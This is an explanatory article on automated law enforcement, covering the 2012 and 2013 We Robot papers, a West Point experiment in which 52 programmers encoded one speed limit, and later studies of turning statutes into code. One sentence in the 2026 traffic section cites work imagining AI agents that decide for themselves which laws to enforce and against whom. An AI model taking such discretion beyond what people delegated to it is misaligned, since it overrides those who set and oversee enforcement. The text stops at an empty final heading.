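# Automated law enforcement and the literal encoding of legal rules

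## What automated law enforcement is and what the 2012 paper warned of

Automated law enforcement is the use of sensors and computers to detect offences, identify who committed them and respond, with little or no human involvement. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are familiar examples. Much of the debate concerns the difference between the rule as written, which is what the text of a law literally requires, and the rule as practised, which is what people do under that law and what officials tolerate.

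The gap can be wide for speed limits. On Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland, the posted limit is 55 miles per hour. Van Doren writes in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that a driver who kept to it would risk a collision from behind, or at least flashing headlights in the mirror. Van Doren suggests the name "optimal hypocrisy" for strict laws with limited enforcement. Police officers help keep the gap open. An officer with a radar gun has a personal threshold, usually above the limit, and stops drivers who exceed it but tickets only some of them.

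This freedom to overlook, warn about or punish a violation is called enforcement discretion. The tolerance is the margin above the limit within which no one enforces the rule. Perfect enforcement leaves no room for either, because the authorities detect and punish every violation or make violations impossible, as with a car that a drunk driver cannot start. Legal scholars took up the idea in the 2000s and often questioned whether perfect enforcement is always desirable, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated ball and strike calls.

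### The authors and their papers

At the 2012 meeting of We Robot, an annual conference on robotics, law and policy, held at the University of Miami, Shay, Conti and colleagues (2012) presented *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, which describes what might go wrong when machines take over the work of police and courts. Lisa Shay taught electrical engineering and computer science at the US Military Academy at West Point, where Gregory Conti directed the Cyber Research Center and John Nelson taught in the department of English and philosophy. The other two authors were Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Samford University in Alabama, and Dominic Larkin. That July, Hartzog and Conti (2012) asked whether legislators had ever written laws with universal enforcement in mind, in *Life Inside a Skinner Box*, a talk they gave with Shay at the DEF CON hacker conference.

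All of the group except Larkin returned to We Robot in April 2013, at Stanford, with "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", an experiment in which 52 programmers automated enforcement of the same speed limit and produced very different numbers of tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) presents it as building on the previous year's question. In a later law review article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) proposed that when one stage of enforcement becomes automatic, human judgement and friction should be kept at another.

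The two conference papers then became chapters 10 and 11 of *Robot Law* (Edward Elgar, 2016), a collection edited by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr. According to Sousa e Silva's (2016) review of the book, the 2012 paper, chapter 10, concludes that automated enforcement could bring significant advantages with adequate safeguards, but that society is not yet ready for it socially, politically or legally.

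### From sensor to penalty

Under the definition that Hartzog and colleagues give in the 2015 article, enforcement is automated when a computer takes readings from "unattended sensors", uses an algorithm to decide whether someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds in some way. The response may be as mild as a warning to the person or a message to the police, but they add that such systems will also be able to impose punishment by themselves. Because the sensors must be unattended, an officer who points a speed gun at a car falls outside the definition. The gun automates the measurement, but the officer still chooses the car and decides what to do about the reading.

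The authors divide enforcement into three stages. Surveillance covers detecting a possible crime, by means ranging from eyewitness reports to cameras, radar and GPS trackers. In 2012 the group listed location, time, tracking, velocity and identification as attributes that could be monitored automatically. Analysis means identifying the suspect and deciding on guilt and sentence, including any trial. Action means carrying out the sentence, which can be a mailed ticket, electronic monitoring, prison or execution.

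Red-light camera enforcement involves all three stages. In the surveillance stage, sensors trigger the camera when a vehicle drives into the junction on red, though many systems allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second. Someone has to choose this tolerance. The camera records the date, the time and the vehicle's speed, and photographs the vehicle entering the junction and again inside it. In the analysis stage, software can read the number plate and look up the registered owner's address. In the action stage, a machine prints a ticket and mails it to that address. Hartzog and colleagues also describe a fuller version, in which software retrieves the driving record and adjudicates the case, and an official gives the result only a cursory inspection.

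In many real systems, a person still reviews cases before tickets are issued. The 2015 article draws on reporting by the journalist Cyrus Farivar from Modesto, California, where police officer Steve Silva reviewed every ticket that the camera company Redflex proposed. About 40 cases awaited him each morning. He checked whether the car had crossed the line, whether the light was red, whether the photograph was clear and whether the driver's face matched the licence records. The work took a few hours a day, and he rejected about 20 percent of the cases.

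Modesto also shows why there is pressure to automate further. Ten times as many cameras would produce roughly 400 cases a day, and the city would need either several officers working only on those cases or a program to decide them instead. Cheap surveillance produces more evidence than people can review, which is an argument for automating the analysis. If the analysis then flags far more violations than before, the same argument applies to automating the penalties, because the alternative is what Hartzog and colleagues call "systemic apathy to identified crimes". A city with a database of unpunished violations is knowingly ignoring them, unlike an officer who never saw a car run a light. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether perfect detection would therefore oblige the state to enforce perfectly.

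Revenue also encourages automation. Philadelphia took in $17 million from red-light camera fines in 2013. Warnings and notices go back to the driver and the agency, and both may change what they do next. Hartzog (2013), in a talk also titled *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, described the whole process as an "iterative feedback loop" and warned that automating any stage could have unintended consequences. Full automation is still not inevitable, as Modesto could have stopped paying an officer to look at photographs but had not done so.

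### The concerns

Hartzog and colleagues sum up the concerns of their earlier papers as inaccuracy, bias, due process, privacy, inflexibility, over-enforcement and abuse. They argue that many of these concerns arise because automation lowers the cost of watching a person, analysing the data and acting on the result, so agencies will do more of all three.

The most obvious risk is error. A sensor captures only some of the facts. A red-light camera, for example, identifies the car but not the driver who committed the offence. An officer who misreads a situation harms one motorist, but a fault in a camera network recurs until somebody notices. According to a December 2025 BBC report cited in CIHT's *Speed cameras*, National Highways, which runs England's main roads, found that a delay between speed cameras and the variable signs that display the limit had caused 2,650 wrongful activations since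 2021. The UK government has promised to refund the fines, remove the penalty points and remedy any incorrect prosecutions.

The 2012 paper acknowledges that automation could either reduce or increase bias. Police discretion leaves room for stereotypes, and a camera that measures every passing car the same way could reduce that harm. But people decide where the cameras go and what the software counts as a violation, and any prejudice in those decisions affects everyone subject to the system. Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argue that American cities have turned to automated traffic enforcement to fill budget gaps and that Black communities increasingly bear the brunt of it.

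The due process concern is that an automated agency can accuse someone with almost no effort, while the accused must spend personal time responding. Hartzog and colleagues compare this to voicemail menus that keep callers away from a human operator. A decision that nobody can reconstruct is also harder to contest. Wendy Grossman, who covered the 2012 conference in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, likened the problem to electronic voting, where the result is hard to audit. She wrote that courts assign blame by retracing the reasoning behind a decision, and that systems were already too complex for that. Hartzog similarly complained that red-light cameras make "the entire process less transparent", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Perfect enforcement*.

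Automated enforcement reduces privacy because sensors must observe everyone to catch a few people, and because agencies can search stored records years later for things nobody was looking for at the time. The threat varies by device. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers* (2026) treats properly regulated speed cameras as a smaller threat than networks of plate readers, which suggests that the privacy concern raised in 2012 applies more to mass collection of data about where people go than to automated ticketing itself.

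Programs are inflexible because their designers must settle every response before they know the circumstances. A police officer, by contrast, can put more effort into responding to the theft of vital medical equipment than the theft of an iPod, an example Hartzog gave in an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Penal code*.

The 2012 paper's clearest example is the necessity defence, which allows a person to break the law when necessary to avoid a harm more serious than the one the law exists to prevent. Shay and colleagues describe a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital, a driver who swerves recklessly around obstructions in the road, and a person under a restraining order whose only way home crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. In each case, the sensor does not measure the fact that justifies breaking the law. Radar, for example, records the car's speed but not the patient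 in the back seat. A roadside officer can hear the driver's explanation and let them go. A driver caught by camera is penalised first and can explain only afterwards, if there is anyone to hear the explanation.

Automation can lead to over-enforcement. Legislators, the authors argue, probably assumed that enforcement would be expensive and therefore rare, and that officers would be lenient. A fine that makes sense when police catch one violation in thousands becomes excessive when a machine catches them all. In the 2013 experiment, a one-hour commute could have brought a typical driver more than 500 tickets, on a route with at most two police cars on a given day.

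Finally, automation makes abuse easier by reducing the effort it takes. In *A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement*, the 2014 conference version of the law review article, Conti, Hartzog and colleagues describe the inefficiencies of manual policing as natural safeguards. An officer needs days to follow a former partner around town but only moments to search a location database. The Cato Institute (2026) reports investigations and prosecutions of American officers for using such databases to stalk former partners, monitor rivals and harass private citizens. Events have confirmed this concern more directly than the others, though the fault lies with people who misused a surveillance tool, and no machine judged or punished anyone.

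### Automation bias and the safeguards

Automation bias, the human tendency to trust automated decisions irrationally, weakens the obvious remedy for most of these problems, which is to have a person check the machine's decisions. Hartzog and colleagues take their account of it from the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who cites studies in which people relied on a computer's decision even when they suspected a malfunction. The reviewer stops looking for other information and approves the program's suggestion as the final decision.

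Silva's refusals in Modesto suggest that people can resist the bias. He had a fixed set of questions and hours to answer them, and he gave citizens the benefit of any doubt. But this is one officer's account, and his caseload was small.

In 2012, Shay and colleagues called for procedures that guard against automation bias and due process violations, and for an opportunity to appeal any punishment. They also wanted designers to minimise breaches of privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures in the United States, and under electronic surveillance statutes. They also described a "technical governor", a mechanism in the technology or in regulation that holds a system below its full capability. Wiretapping law works this way, since police could monitor far more calls than they do but need authorisation.

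The appeal is the most important of these safeguards because it is where a necessity defence or a faulty reading would come to light, but it protects only people who have the time to use it. At the 2013 conference, the law professor Harry Surden pointed to automatic copyright takedowns on sites such as YouTube, where software often removes legitimate material, and argued that appealing should be as easy as the takedown itself.

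### Traffic enforcement in 2026

Traffic law remains the field in which automation has gone furthest. Police in England and Wales recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, the most since comparable records began in 2011, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Speeding offences up nine per cent in a year*. The figure comes from the Home Office's official statistics, *Police powers and procedures* (2026). It counts speeding offences rather than camera tickets, so it doesn't show exactly how many were detected automatically. Speeding made up 86 percent of all recorded motoring offences. Of all driving offences, 51 percent led to a retraining course and 37 percent to a fixed penalty, so for most drivers the analysis stage no longer includes a trial.

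The United States is more divided. *Speeding into the Future*, an undated article on the backlash against traffic cameras, counts 18 states and 36 cities with explicit bans, and reports that voters rejected cameras in 39 of 43 local referendums. In Massachusetts, by contrast, Governor Maura Healey has proposed wider use of automated enforcement, and in May 2026 legislators were working on a bill to let cities and towns use cameras to ticket drivers for speeding and for running red lights and stop signs.

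All of these systems apply a threshold that someone set in advance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes future AI agents that could watch ordinary CCTV for traffic violations and issue citations, and that might in time exercise enforcement discretion, deciding for themselves which laws to enforce and against whom.

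## How 52 programmers encoded one speed limit

In their 2013 experiment, Shay, Conti, Hartzog and Nelson let programmers set such thresholds themselves. Speeding looks like one of the easiest offences to automate. It is usually a strict liability offence, so a driver can be guilty without intending to speed or knowing the limit. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* states the natural assumption that a program should only have to compare the car's speed with the legal maximum.

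### The assignment

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, none of them trained in law. Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that found speeding violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica, which covered the conference in April 2013, quotes the paper's description of the two datasets they received. One held speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's late-model Toyota Prius, recorded over an hour-long drive. The other held the speed limits, which the researchers had compiled by hand to be realistic.

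Everyone worked from the same numbers, so faulty sensors or missing data cannot explain why one program issued more tickets than another.

The students received different instructions, and accounts of the groups differ. According to the passage in Ars Technica, the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification, a more exact statement of what the program had to do, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy. Robohub instead says the programmers had to choose for themselves between the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and its intent, which would allow for minor infractions. The passage in Ars Technica also mentions a "third group" that heard the specification explained aloud. The study therefore most likely had three groups, one following the letter of the law, one its intent and one the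 specification.

### The results

Some programs issued no tickets for the trip. Others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, so the total for a single commute could pass 500. Programs written by students who had the specification varied less, but they still did not all give the same result. The tickets differed in type as well as number.

A driver could get five hundred tickets without driving recklessly. If the car had recorded its speed once a second, 500 readings above the limit would add up to a little over eight minutes, or about 14 percent of an hour's drive. Some of the speeding was also largely outside the driver's control, since on hilly stretches the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre sees this as a reason for a buffer zone, because drivers cannot control their speed that precisely.

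After the assignment, the researchers discussed the programs with the students. Some students, especially those who had followed the letter of the law, had found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the students said no, except for one who, Robohub reports, would accept it if she could build in a backdoor exempting herself.

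That answer is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who drive slightly too fast have an interest in not being caught, whether or not the enforcement is fair. But it does show that the students could write a program to match an instruction without believing anyone should use it.

### What a speed limit leaves open

A program that enforces a speed limit needs several numbers besides the one on the sign. Its basic test is whether *v* > *L* + *m*, where *v* is the measured speed, *L* is the limit and *m* is the tolerance. A programmer who follows the rule as written sets *m* to zero. The test applies to each reading separately, so the programmer also has to decide how many tickets to issue for a long run of readings above *L* + *m*.

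The largest differences come from deciding what counts as one offence. An officer with a radar gun takes a reading and stops the car, so nobody has to ask how many offences the driver committed in the previous ten minutes. A sensor inside the car keeps recording throughout the drive. The 2013 paper describes two options, counting every reading above the limit as a separate offence or counting all consecutive readings above it as one. A rule that only prohibits driving above 55 mph is compatible with both.

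If each reading above the limit counts as an offence, a driver's punishment depends on how often the sensor takes a measurement. Counting each continuous stretch of speeding as one offence is closer to how people ordinarily talk about speeding, but the programmer has to define when a stretch ends. In a 55 mph zone, a driver who drifts between 54 and 56 mph for a minute might begin a new offence every few seconds. The programmer could require the car to stay below the limit for 30 seconds before a new offence can start, but would have to invent that figure. The programmer must also decide whether a driver who passes from a 55 mph zone into a 45 mph zone at a steady 60 mph has committed one offence or two.

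The choice that people notice first is how much speeding to tolerate. Most American police officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica, but a program needs a definite figure. That figure could be a fixed number of miles per hour or a percentage of the limit. The choice matters because 5 mph is 20 percent of a 25 mph limit but only 9 percent of a 55 mph limit. The right margin also depends on its purpose. It could be very small if it only covers speedometer errors, but it would have to be larger to cover speed changes on hills, and larger still to match police leniency.

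A program can take the duration of speeding into account in two ways. It might ignore short bursts, so that a driver who briefly accelerates to overtake a lorry gets no ticket, or it might ticket both short and long episodes but treat the long ones as more serious. The paper raised the question of whether time above the limit should affect the severity of the offence. An officer who relies on a single radar reading does not have to answer that question, because the reading contains no information about duration.

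The sampling rate is an engineering decision, and whoever makes it may not be thinking about law. A faster sensor produces more readings of the same driving, while a slower one can miss a short burst of speed. A program that looks for peak speeds may therefore find an offence in one car's data and none in another's, even if both cars were driven identically.

Other relevant facts never reach the program. Hartzog and colleagues quote the 2013 paper's argument that any model of the law and the physical world is a simplification that will leave out potholes, fallen trees and ice. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a robotic car slides through a stop sign in the snow and records a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning. In another example, a car crawls along a freeway at 15 mph because a repair crew left behind an electronic construction-zone sign. The students' table of limits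 had the same weakness, because a program can only enforce the limits somebody has entered.

### A worked example

An invented trip shows how much these choices matter. The limit is 55 mph throughout, and the sensor takes one reading a second. The car goes over the limit three times, first for 40 seconds with a peak of 57 mph, then for 100 seconds with a peak of 61, and finally for 60 seconds with a peak of 66. It is above 65 mph for only a few seconds.

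| Rule in the program | Tickets at one reading a second | Tickets at two readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading above 55 mph | 200 | 400 |
| One ticket per stretch above 55 mph | 3 | 3 |
| One per stretch, with a 5 mph tolerance | 2 | 2 |
| One per stretch, with a 10 mph tolerance | 1 | 1 |
| One per stretch, if it lasts more than 90 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| One per stretch, with a 10 mph tolerance and at least 60 seconds above 65 mph | 0 | 0 |

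The driving is the same in every row. The first figure is the total seconds above the limit, 40 + 100 + 60, and it doubles when the sensor takes twice as many readings. The other figures stay the same unless the faster sensor picks up a momentary dip that splits one stretch into two.

Two of the programs each issue one ticket, but for different stretches of driving. The one with a 10 mph tolerance penalises the driver for briefly reaching 66 mph, while the one with a 90-second minimum ignores that and penalises the longer stretch that peaked at 61 mph. The two programmers differed on whether high speed or persistence makes the offence serious. Because their ticket counts are the same, the range of totals in the experiment may understate how far the programs differed.

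The choices also interact. Suppose that the car spent a total of 25 seconds above 60 mph. A program with a 5 mph tolerance that issued a ticket for each one-second reading would produce 25 tickets, more than eight times as many as a program with no tolerance that issued one ticket for each continuous stretch of speeding.

### Ambiguity and harshness

The experiment supports two separate conclusions. The text of a speed limit does not determine what the program should do, and a program that enforces the rule as written is harsher than the police. Either could be true without the other. If a legislature defined the offence as one continuous stretch above the limit with no tolerance, competent programmers would write equivalent programs, but all of them would ticket a driver whose car crept up to 56 mph on a hill. Programmers could also disagree widely about a law while all their programs were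 more lenient than the average officer.

The best evidence of ambiguity would be disagreement among people with identical instructions. The full range, from no tickets to more than 500, is weaker evidence if some students were following the letter of the law and others its intent, because the researchers' instructions would then have caused part of the gap. The group with the specification is more informative, because its programs still disagreed even though a computer scientist and a lawyer had both approved the text. Some of that disagreement could be ordinary programming error, which is common in student work and isn't evidence of legal ambiguity. The researchers attributed the variation in the experiment to legal interpretations and assumptions, which is plausible given the range of defensible answers in the worked example.

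The 500 tickets are also less clear evidence of harshness than they seem, because the total depends on treating every reading as a new offence, which a ban on driving faster than 55 mph does not specify. A programmer could enforce the same ban without any leniency, count each stretch of speeding as one offence, and issue far fewer tickets for the same commute. Much of the total therefore comes from how a programmer resolved an ambiguity. The hills are better evidence because, however it counts offences, a program with no tolerance will penalise a driver who has set the cruise control to the limit, and few officers would stop that car.

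The Oxford Uehiro Centre distinguishes an algorithm that gets the facts wrong from one that gets them right where some discretion would be preferable. The hill is an example of the second kind. The car really was above the limit, so more accurate sensors would not help this driver. Whether the program should overlook the violation depends on the value of leniency, which driving data cannot determine.

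Each of the 52 programs would presumably have treated two drivers with identical data the same way, but the same driver could have received no tickets under one program and hundreds under another. Enforcement by human officers varies from one roadside stop to the next, whereas automated enforcement would vary with the software an agency chose.

### How far the results reach

The evidence comes from one driver, one car and one trip. Hartzog and colleagues call the driver "typical", but a single commuter's data cannot show that. A route with fewer hills or a more cautious driver would have produced fewer tickets from the strictest programs, so their count applies only to this commute.

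The setting also differed from real software development. The students were completing an assignment, and nobody had to pay the tickets. A city that mailed a driver 500 fines for one journey would quickly get complaints and change the program. A supplier would normally test its system on sample trips before selling it, and an official might notice that the totals were absurd. The experiment shows what programmers may produce without those checks, but it doesn't show that real agencies would deploy such programs.

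The students' lack of legal training is a less convincing objection. A lawyer might have told them that courts would not accept a separate offence for each second, but adding lawyers does not reliably solve the problem. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) found that teams encoding a bankruptcy statute mostly produced incorrect legal advice even when they included a legal expert.

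The experiment applies more directly to systems that follow a car throughout its journey, such as a tracker or the car's own computer, than to fixed cameras. A fixed camera measures a passing car at one place, so there is normally only one possible violation, and programmers don't have to decide how to count multiple readings. They have to choose a tolerance for both kinds of system.

The students' programs diverged even though their task was in other respects easy. They had clean numerical data and a law that required no judgement about the driver's state of mind. According to Robohub, the researchers doubted that laws involving culpability could be automated at all, because a machine would have difficulty determining it. They also warned that speed is not the same as recklessness and that an automated system would have to be especially sure whom it was accusing, but the students did not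 have to deal with either issue.

Despite these limits, the experiment shows that a simple law can lead reasonable programmers to write very different programs, because one clear example is enough to prove the point. Researchers would need more laws, more drivers and professional developers to find out how often this happens or how large the differences would be in working systems.

### What the authors recommended

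Hartzog told Ars Technica that converting even a simple law into code was "significantly more complicated than one thought". The paper's main practical advice was that the responsible legislature or enforcement agency should draft a software specification and rigorously test the resulting program. In their presentation, Hartzog and Conti also suggested a committee or organisation to set standards for automated enforcement, and said the code should be open to examination.

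The experiment gives some direct support for using a specification, since the students who had one disagreed less. But a specification can also make programs agree on a bad result. If it told every programmer to issue a ticket per reading, the programs would agree closely but issue hundreds of tickets. A specification moves the important decisions out of the code and into a document that officials and lawyers can read, which is useful only if they read it with actual cases in mind. Similarly, someone has to decide how many tickets a sample trip should produce before a test can show that a program has produced the wrong number.

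Who decides is therefore as important as the technical standard. The authors cautioned against outsourcing the coding of law to third parties, because details that look minor can greatly change the result and should be settled by someone with rule-making authority. If a contractor sets the tolerance at 10 mph, drivers in a 55 mph zone can do 65 without a ticket, although no legislator has voted for that. Setting it at zero removes a margin that local police may have allowed for decades. Open code would at least let the public see which tolerance the contractor chose.

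Private companies already make decisions of this kind. Surden, who moderated the session, gave the example of TurboTax, a program that many Americans use to prepare their tax returns. Its designers had to make many judgements about what tax law means, and he said the Internal Revenue Service accepts them more or less without question.

The authors also wanted designers to consider second-order effects, such as changes in traffic flow. Drivers might slow down, or they might resist. Hartzog and colleagues wrote in a 2015 article that few people would tolerate 500 tickets in an hour, and that the experiment had led them to study how people counter surveillance. One of their examples is a film that drivers put over their number plates to defeat red-light cameras.

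## Whether other laws and other coders show the same disagreement

Two years before the speed-limit experiment, Surden (2011) argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are relatively predictable, or "determinate". Predictability depends on how many choices officials have, such as which rules apply, what the words mean and whether to make an exception. Officials have few choices in applying income tax law but many in constitutional disputes about free speech. One of Surden's examples of a determinate rule is a ban on driving faster than 65 mph, as opposed to a ban on driving at "unsafe speeds".

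According to Escher and colleagues, much of the scholarship assumes that a clear law is straightforward to translate into code. Surden, however, called determinacy a necessary but not sufficient condition, and noted that a programmer who encodes a law also interprets it.

The speed-limit results fit this more cautious version. The legal outcome is predictable for a driver doing 50 mph in a 55 mph zone, and no sensible program would issue a ticket. The programs disagreed about how to treat small excesses over the limit and how many offences to count, which on a real road depend on an officer's choices. Speeding law is therefore less determinate than its wording suggests.

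### Errors in the clear part of a statute

Escher and colleagues chose a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code that is partly clear and partly vague. It lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support and similar obligations, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". That phrase is vague, but the list has a clear structure. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so someone who owes child support and medical bills still has to pay the child support but may be released from the medical bills.

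Fifteen teams each had up to five hours to build a tool that questions a debtor and predicts whether the passage applies. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and a law student. Only two of the fifteen tools handled the three kinds of debt correctly, one from the six teams with a law student and one from the nine teams without.

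Several programmers thought the items on the list depended on each other and concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this seemed wrong but decided it was what the text meant. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

The law students generally understood the passage but had trouble explaining it to their partners. Most wrote an outline, a flowchart or pseudocode. Some of these documents omitted whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes", and others omitted how to handle a person with several debts. The programmers treated the documents as final, sometimes even when the law student asked for a change. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one successful mixed team, the law student learned how the code was organised, and both partners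 kept returning to the meaning of the law.

This complicates the 2013 advice to write a specification, because a specification is also a translation of the law and can introduce errors.

The participants did not notice their mistakes. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the court use. The West Point students were warier of their own programs, perhaps because hundreds of tickets for one commute are obviously absurd, while wrong advice about a debt is hard to tell from correct advice.

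Escher and colleagues acknowledge that students working for an afternoon may do worse than a company that has refined its software for decades. But there is some evidence of similar problems in commercial software. For *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025), Lynn, Kim and colleagues interviewed 38 regulators, lawyers, worker advocates, managers and workers about software that schedules shifts under American "Fair Workweek" laws, which generally require about two weeks' notice of a schedule. They found that official guidance was often not detailed enough to turn into software requirements, and that vendors may have too little financial incentive to encode each city's rules. Interviews cannot show how often the resulting programs are wrong.

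### Clear words, missing procedure

A law can use clear words throughout and still not determine a result. In Italy, a national calculation fixes how many proportional seats each party or coalition wins in the Chamber of Deputies, and a second calculation spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, leftover seats go to the parties or coalitions with the largest remainders, except those that have already reached their national total. But the law does not specify how the calculations for different constituencies interact. If officials work through the constituencies one at a time, a party that reaches its total early gets no leftover seats in later ones, so the order affects who is elected.

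Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, applied three readings of this step to the votes from the September 2022 election. Crafa had earlier identified the readings from the text alone. With the order in the official worksheets, the one-at-a-time reading changed four of the deputies elected under the reading that officials use. Across 1,000 random orders, it produced 560 different outcomes. With the official order, the third reading left two seats that no rule in the text could fill. The procedures documented in practice gave the same national party totals but elected some different people.

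As with counting speeding offences, the programmer has to supply a procedure that the legislature never wrote. Italy avoids conflicting results because a single national office does the calculation. Coppola cautions that the three readings are possible as algorithms, but a court would not necessarily accept them all.

### Disagreement among trained coders

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested three coders who, unlike the West Point students, had legal training. They were research assistants who had already worked together on a project to encode Australian legislation. Each separately translated sections of the Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a language for expressing what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In the first week they encoded exceptions to copyright infringement, such as use for research or news reporting. They then spent two hours agreeing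 on a vocabulary of basic terms before encoding other sections in the second week.

| Average similarity between pairs of coders | Week 1, no agreed vocabulary | Week 2, agreed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The clean-up standardised names and tenses, removed words such as "the" and repaired some faulty rules. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about style. The figures still exaggerate the legal disagreement, because the researchers compared the text of the rules and not their effects. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or split into two, and these versions would not match even though they always give the same result.

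Other differences concerned the law. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. Where the Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, two coders marked them as obligations and the third did not. The shared vocabulary probably helped the coders agree, but the study cannot show by how much because it had only three coders and used different sections each week.

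Comparing the programs' decisions is a better test. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) did this for nine encodings, all written by language models, of ten EU provisions. A solver searched for sets of facts on which two encodings of the same provision gave different answers. Similarity in structure did not predict whether two encodings would decide cases alike, which is another reason to interpret the copyright percentages cautiously. Some disagreements matched controversies in legal commentary, so they were not all coding mistakes. But the models had only the provision itself, without the definitions and case law a lawyer would consult, and some disagreements might disappear with that context.

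A single model's output can also vary between attempts. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and o3 encode an Australian telecommunications code. The encodings were not fully repeatable even when the researchers followed OpenAI's guidelines for reproducible results.

### Language models that apply the text directly

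A language model can also apply a legal text to the facts without writing a program first. This removes the need to settle every case in advance, but it also leaves no coded rule for people to inspect beforehand.

Current models can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested several systems on questions about legal documents under twelve conditions. The model Astra gave the same answer every time on 28 of 30 questions, but six of those 28 answers were wrong. In further tests, Sonnet was right on 70 of the 76 questions it answered the same way every time, and Gemini-3.5-Flash on 66 of 77. Repeating a question is therefore not a reliable way to check whether an answer is correct.

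Vague words and conflicting sources are harder for models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models were unstable when judging the ordinary meaning of legal terms, though it also cites a study in which they reliably tracked human consensus under controlled conditions. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models fully passed 20.4 percent of questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9 percent of the others. That benchmark tests legal research, which is broader than applying a supplied rule.

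*Know Your Limits* (2026) compared direct reading with encoding as ways to decide whether a statement follows from a legal text. Models that read the text directly drew more conclusions, while a solver working on an encoded version often returned "neutral" because it lacked the information to decide. One explanation is that a model fills gaps with assumptions that a solver cannot make. But a neutral result might also mean that the encoding left out something any reader would take for granted.

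These studies do not give many models the same statute and the same facts, as the West Point study did with programmers, so they cannot show how much the number of tickets issued for one drive would vary from model to model.

### What better methods can fix

One proposed remedy is for lawyers and programmers to write the code together. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed a programming language, Catala, for this purpose. Statutes usually state a general rule first and add exceptions later, whereas programs often have to check the special cases first. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts profit from the sale of a home, then caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and denies the exemption to people who have used it in the previous two years. In Catala, the code follows the order of the statute, and a later passage can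 override an earlier one. A lawyer can check each paragraph against the code beside it, which should reduce the communication failures that Escher and colleagues saw. While encoding French family benefits, the team found a bug in the official implementation.

Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core steps of translating Catala into executable code are correct, but this does not show that the coders understood the law. Catala measures durations in days, for instance, so someone still has to decide how many days "two years" means. Catala is intended for areas such as taxes, benefits and monetary penalties, where the law defines its categories well and little human judgement is expected.

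Governments could also publish official machine-readable rules, an approach known as Rules as Code. Companies would no longer need to interpret the law themselves, and someone with authority would make the choices, as the 2013 authors wanted. Deciding what the official code may add is difficult. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, quotes Waddington's view that the code should be "traceable to the legislation" and should not add assumptions about procedures or implementation. But code for the speed limit or the Italian seat allocation cannot run without such assumptions. An official version would have to leave those gaps open or fill them with choices that the legislature did not make.

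Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that coders historically aimed for a literal translation and that researchers now question the value of doing so. Even official code would not always be final. Witt and colleagues explain that in Australia only courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and courts cannot give advice before a real dispute arises.

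Testing against real cases can reveal errors that the coders share. Coppola's program reproduced 389 of the 391 seats it modelled, and comparing names with the official results exposed misreadings of single sentences in the law. Bae (2026) argues in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that researchers usually grade legal programs against answers from someone who read the same law, so a program can score well by repeating the grader's mistake.

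Bae instead tested rules for deciding whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise against 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. Bae's own rule matched 83 to 86 percent of the disclosures, and adding one transitional provision raised agreement to 89 to 90 percent. The disclosures also matched Bae's reading of a disputed part of that provision in 130 of the 189 cases where it mattered. Bae also had four language models write the rules. Giving them the right provisions appeared to help less when the results were graded against the disclosures than against Bae's own reading, partly because of how the study was designed.

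Such tests need records, which a new law does not have. Even where records exist, they show what people did, which may not be what the law required, since a company can misreport its status. Tests also cannot turn a judgement into a formula. One of Bae's comparison cases concerns German minimum treatment volumes for hospitals, where some decisions depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still entitled to provide the treatment rose from 34 to 64 percent over the years studied.

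### When programs are stricter than practice

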